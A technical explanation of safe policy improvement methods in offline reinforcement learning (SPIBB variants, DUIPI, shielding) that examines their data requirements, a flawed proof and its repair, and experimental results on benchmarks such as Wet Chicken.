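- $2\,|S|\,|A|/\delta$ appears in $L$ because the error limit has to hold for every state-action pair at once. It sits inside a logarithm, so confidence is cheap.
- $2^{|S|}$ is the number of possible sets of next states. The estimate could give too much probability to any of these sets, and the limit has to cover them all.
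- $V_{\max}$, the largest possible size of an expected return, converts an error in probabilities into an error in value.
- $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective number of steps over which errors add up, which is 20 at $\gamma=0.95$.
- Part of the factor 4 comes from counting the error twice, because the model can be wrong about the new policy and about the baseline.

The bracket is the estimated gain. If the new policy looks 3 points better than the baseline on the estimated model, the permitted loss falls by 3. The estimated gain is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies that Πb-SPIBB may return. But nobody knows it before training, so it can't be used to choose $N_\wedge$.

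The theorem extends an earlier one by Petrik and colleagues, which requires a quarter as many visits per pair, but for every pair in the problem. A single unvisited pair makes that earlier guarantee meaningless, as happened in all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. Πb-SPIBB copies the baseline for such pairs, so they don't have this effect on its guarantee.

### Two million visits per pair

Scholl and colleagues worked out what the theorem requires on Wet Chicken, the river with 25 states and five actions. They asked for a margin of 8 points, which is more than a quarter of the baseline's performance. With $\gamma=0.95$, $V_{\max}=20$ and $\delta=0.05$, and without the estimated gain, the threshold is

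$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}=80{,}000\times25.85\approx2.07\text{ million}.$$

The paper gives 1,832,114 instead, which matches $\delta=0.95$, a confidence of only 5%. Its formula also omits the square on $V_{\max}$. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that the threshold is out of reach.

In the main comparison, the baseline paddled back at half strength in 2% of its visits to the middle square, so collecting two million trials of that action would require about 100 million visits. At one decision a minute, that many visits would take almost 200 years.

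Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds only 15% to the threshold. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.99 to look further ahead multiplies the threshold by 25, even if $V_{\max}$ stays the same.

At a threshold of 7, which did best on this benchmark, the theorem allows a loss of up to about 4,300 points, before subtracting the estimated gain. The optimal policy earns only 43.1 points in this task, so the theorem does not explain why Πb-SPIBB did well in the worst runs. The evidence that Πb-SPIBB is safe at practical settings is experimental, as it is for the methods without a theorem.

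### The flaw in Soft-SPIBB's proof

Soft-SPIBB allows small changes even to rarely tried actions, so its proof has to limit how the resulting errors add up. Nadjahi and colleagues assumed that uncertainty doesn't grow too fast from one step to the next. Let $e(s,a)$ be the error term of a pair, and let $(s',a')$ be the next pair when the baseline chooses the next action. The assumption is that some constant $\kappa<1/\gamma$ satisfies

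$$\mathbb E\big[e(s',a')\mid s,a\big]\;\le\;\kappa\,e(s,a)$$

for every pair. The proof carries the uncertainty of later steps back to the present. Each step multiplies it by at most $\kappa$ and discounts it by $\gamma$, so the total is at most

$$e(s,a)\,\big(1+\kappa\gamma+(\kappa\gamma)^2+\dots\big)=\frac{e(s,a)}{1-\kappa\gamma}.$$

This sum is finite only if $\kappa\gamma$ is below 1.

Scholl and colleagues disproved the assumption with a simple environment in which a starting state has a single action that leads to one of $n$ end states with equal probability. If there are four end states and the log contains 100 visits to the start, each end state has about 25 visits. The error term is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so it is twice as large at the end states as at the start. In general it is $\sqrt n$ times as large, and an uneven split of the visits makes the average larger still. At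 $\gamma=0.95$ the assumption allows growth by a factor of less than 1.053, so two end states are enough to violate it.

More data doesn't help, because visits to the start are always divided among the end states. The problem also occurs outside artificial cases. In Random MDPs, where every action has four possible next states, Scholl found that at least 30 of the 200 pairs violated the assumption even with 10,000 trajectories.

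The theorem's guarantee would be weak even if the assumption were true. If uncertainty stayed level from step to step ($\kappa=1$), one term of the bound would still permit a loss of about 3,100 points on Wet Chicken with a budget of only 0.01. The flaw removes the proof for Soft-SPIBB but doesn't make the method any less safe than it was in experiments.

### The repair

Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB does without the assumption because of its second condition, which requires the policy's choices to look no worse than the baseline's on the recorded returns. Scholl and colleagues prove that

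$$\Pr\Big(\rho(\pi)\ge\rho(\pi_b)-\frac{\epsilon\,G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\ge1-\delta ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget and $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the return in a single run. The proof has four steps:

1. Write the difference in performance as a discounted sum over the states that the new policy visits. Each state contributes $\sum_a[\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)]\,Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$.
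2. Replace each true value $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ by the average recorded return plus an error.
3. The part with the recorded returns cannot be negative, because of the second condition.
4. The error part costs at most $\epsilon\,G_{\max}$ in each state, because of the budget. The discounted number of steps is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Nadjahi and colleagues had a similar theorem, but its condition used action values computed from the estimated model. Their error bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent observations, and Scholl and colleagues saw no way to apply it to values computed from a model. Recorded returns can meet its requirements, but returns that follow two nearby visits in one long trajectory are not independent, because they share most of their rewards. Scholl and colleagues therefore tried leaving out returns until the correlation between the remaining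 ones was at most 0.01, and performance fell only slightly.

The visit counts don't appear in this bound. They determine how much change the budget allows. On Wet Chicken $G_{\max}$ is 40, so a budget of 0.01 gives a margin of

$$\frac{0.01\times40}{0.05}=8 .$$

At 99% confidence, this budget lets the policy switch completely from one action to another only after 810,000 trials of each. After 8,100 trials of each, the policy can move a tenth of the probability from one to the other. Πb-SPIBB changes nothing until the full threshold is reached, so the soft version can start to improve much earlier. The setting that performed best in the main comparison, $\epsilon=1$ with $\delta=1$, would permit a loss of 800 points, with no confidence that the loss would stay within that limit.

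A smaller error term allows more change for the same guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance of the returns, while one by Maurer and Pontil uses their measured variance. Suppose the returns after an action have a standard deviation of 8 on Wet Chicken's scale of 0 to 80. With 100,000 trials, Maurer and Pontil's error term is about a quarter of Hoeffding's. With 100 trials it is about a third larger, because it includes a correction for uncertainty in the measured variance.

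### DUIPI's approximate bound

DUIPI already computes a standard deviation $\sigma_Q$ for each action value, so it can produce a lower bound without further work. If the value follows a normal distribution, then

$$\Pr\big(Q(s,a)>\hat Q(s,a)-\xi\,\sigma_Q(s,a)\big)=F(\xi),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A penalty strength of $\xi=2.33$ gives 99% confidence, and $\xi=3.09$ gives 99.9%. This is weaker than a theorem, since $\sigma_Q$ is itself approximate.

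DUIPI's bound has the advantage of applying directly to the policy's performance, so an engineer can compare it with the baseline's performance and may find that the new policy is almost certainly better. The bound for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is always below the baseline, however much data there is, because the policy can change only if the budget is positive. Scholl found a refinement that subtracts a term from the permitted loss, but on Wet Chicken it lowered that loss from 8 to 7.73 at best. However, the engineer knows the bound for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB before training, and DUIPI's only afterwards.

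### A test with meaningful bounds

Scholl and colleagues then repeated the Wet Chicken experiment with settings chosen to give useful bounds at 99% confidence. They made the baseline act at random in 20% of steps, which lowered its performance to 29.5. They left out Πb-SPIBB because it would only have copied the baseline. The table shows the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs and includes two versions of the restriction, which differ in the error term.

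| Steps in the log | Restriction, Hoeffding | Restriction, Maurer and Pontil | DUIPI | Restriction's bound | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 21.5 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 21.5 | 37.6 |

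With 10,000 logged steps, no method gained noticeably on the baseline. DUIPI chose the baseline's most common action in every state until the log had 50,000 steps. The restriction was slightly ahead at 50,000 and 100,000 steps. At 500,000 steps, DUIPI was far ahead, and its bound guaranteed an improvement of nearly 8 points, while the restriction's bound allowed a loss of 8 points.

So with ample data and settings chosen for the guarantee, the penalty did best even in the worst runs. This reverses the main result on the same river, where DUIPI did worse than all the restrictions in the worst runs. It may have helped that the penalty was more than four times as strong as the $\xi=0.5$ of the main comparison and that the baseline explored twice as much, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects. DUIPI was again the hybrid that combines the penalty with a rule against untried actions.

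The bounds held in every run, although 1% of runs could have violated them. This suggests that the restriction's bound is too loose. DUIPI's approximations did no visible harm here, which is reassuring, but errors might be more strongly correlated in another environment.

With a million steps, requiring 99.9% confidence left DUIPI's 1%-CVaR at 38.0. With 500,000 steps it fell from 37.7 to 35.4, and with fewer steps DUIPI again chose only the baseline's most common actions. The restriction lost at most half a point with a million steps. Tightening its margin lowered performance more. Halving the budget raised the bound from 21.5 to 25.5 but lowered the 1%-CVaR of the better version from 35.4 to 33.2.

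### Splitting actions into two-way choices

About two thirds of the logarithm in the Wet Chicken calculation comes from $2^{|S|}$, which is there because an action could lead to any state. *More for Less* removes this term by splitting each action into a chain of steps that each have two possible outcomes.

Suppose an action leads to three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the new version, it leads to the first state with probability 0.5 and otherwise to an auxiliary state, which leads to the second state with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.4. The overall probabilities are unchanged, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The auxiliary state gives no reward, adds no discounting and offers only one action, so every policy performs exactly as before.

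Later steps in the chain have fewer trials behind them. This does no harm, because the policy has no choice there and so can't depart from the baseline. The new threshold is

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{8\,|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}.$$

The chain is used only in the proof, so Πb-SPIBB doesn't change. Because each step has only two outcomes, a second version of the bound can calculate the range of plausible probabilities more exactly, from a beta distribution. The table gives the number of visits each pair needs for Wet Chicken as above, and for larger problems with four actions, $V_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.1.

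| Bound | Wet Chicken | 100 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theorem | 2.07 million | 100 million | 900 million |
| Two outcomes per step | 1.18 million | 21 million | 27 million |
| Two outcomes, beta distribution | 0.87 million | 16 million | 22 million |

The original data requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, while the new ones grow only with the logarithm of that number. The original theorem remains better for problems with very few states and many actions. Even the best bound requires far more data than anyone is likely to have.

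*More for Less* therefore starts with a practical threshold, computes the loss that the original theorem permits there, and finds the smaller thresholds at which the new bounds permit the same loss. On the five-by-five grid, Πb-SPIBB with the smallest threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. The saving is real, but it comes entirely from the lower threshold. At 95% confidence, the two-outcome bound would reduce a threshold of 20 on that grid to about 11. An engineer who chose 11 without using the bound would get the same policy, and in both cases the guaranteed margin is too wide to be useful.

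### Pooling trials and ruling out actions

Another way to reach a high threshold is to count each trial towards several state-action pairs. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* does this when pairs are known to share the same probabilities. For example, a valve might fail equally often at every load. The engineer has to know which probabilities are equal, but not their values.

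Suppose a grid has the same slip probabilities everywhere. If 100 pairs have 20 trials each, all 100 can share the log's 2,000 trials. A threshold of a million visits would then require only 10,000 per pair. The safety proof still applies because the method only pools trials of the same random event.

The second technique rules out actions before using any data. For each state, it computes the return the best policy would get if every random outcome were the worst possible. For each action, it computes the highest return that could follow if every outcome were the best possible. If an action earns at most 4 with the best outcomes and the state is worth at least 5 even with the worst, no optimal policy takes that action. This requires knowing the rewards and which outcomes are possible, but not how likely those outcomes are.

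In tests on five problems with 1,024 runs each, pooling cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on the five-by-five grid and in a biased game of rock-paper-scissors. Ruling out actions saved about as much data on two other problems, but had no effect on the first two or the fifth. A more precise way of ruling out actions, which uses a logic solver, was too slow. One solver took six hours to show that a single pair on the grid could not be ruled out, and another had no answer after twelve hours.

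Pooling also made some of the worst runs worse. On three of the problems, the 10%- and 1%-CVaR fell below the baseline for some log sizes, and they fell further with pooling than without it. Because pooled pairs share an estimate, one unlucky estimate can worsen the policy in many states at once. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the problem and kept the savings in data. Engineers who pool trials should therefore also raise the threshold.

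None of these losses violated the guarantee, but the guarantee was very weak. At 95% confidence it allowed a loss of about 2,895 on the taxi problem. In rock-paper-scissors it allowed a loss of 41 points at a threshold of 200 and 19 points at a threshold of 1,000.

### A guarantee against hazards

Galesloot and colleagues add a guarantee of a different kind, on the chance of reaching an unsafe state. Their shield replaces each estimated transition probability with an interval. If the log contains $N$ trials of an action, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

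$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted probability of error divided by the number of possible transitions. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. It allows an action only if the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state is still above $1-\theta$, provided the safest actions follow. With 90% confidence in their experiments, every action that the shield allows also meets this standard in the real environment.

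The intervals are wide when there is little data. On a grid with 64 states, four actions and three possible outcomes per action, $\eta$ is about 0.69 after 10 trials and 0.07 after 1,000. So with few trials, the shield depends mostly on what the engineer specified, which is probably why it helps most with small logs.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times per log size on four benchmarks. The largest was a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, for which they set $\theta$ to 0.01. In that game, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one at every log size. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative return. The shield improved both SPIBB and DUIPI, so these gains aren't a reason to prefer restrictions over penalties.

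The guarantee assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the standard, which can fail when the intervals are wide. When it does, the program allows the safest action available and any others nearly as safe, but the theorem no longer applies. Risk can also build up over an episode, because the shield evaluates each action as if the safest ones would follow. Two actions in a row that each carry an immediate 20% risk give a total risk of 36%, although a shield with $\theta$ slightly above 0.2 could allow both.

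Shielded SPIBB aims to improve on the shielded baseline rather than the original, and the shielded baseline may perform worse than the original if the shield blocks profitable actions that carry a small risk. A fixed $\theta$ also becomes less strict as the log grows, because narrower intervals make more actions look acceptable. The shielded baseline's performance fell for this reason in some benchmarks, so an engineer with a large log may need a lower $\theta$ than one with a small log.
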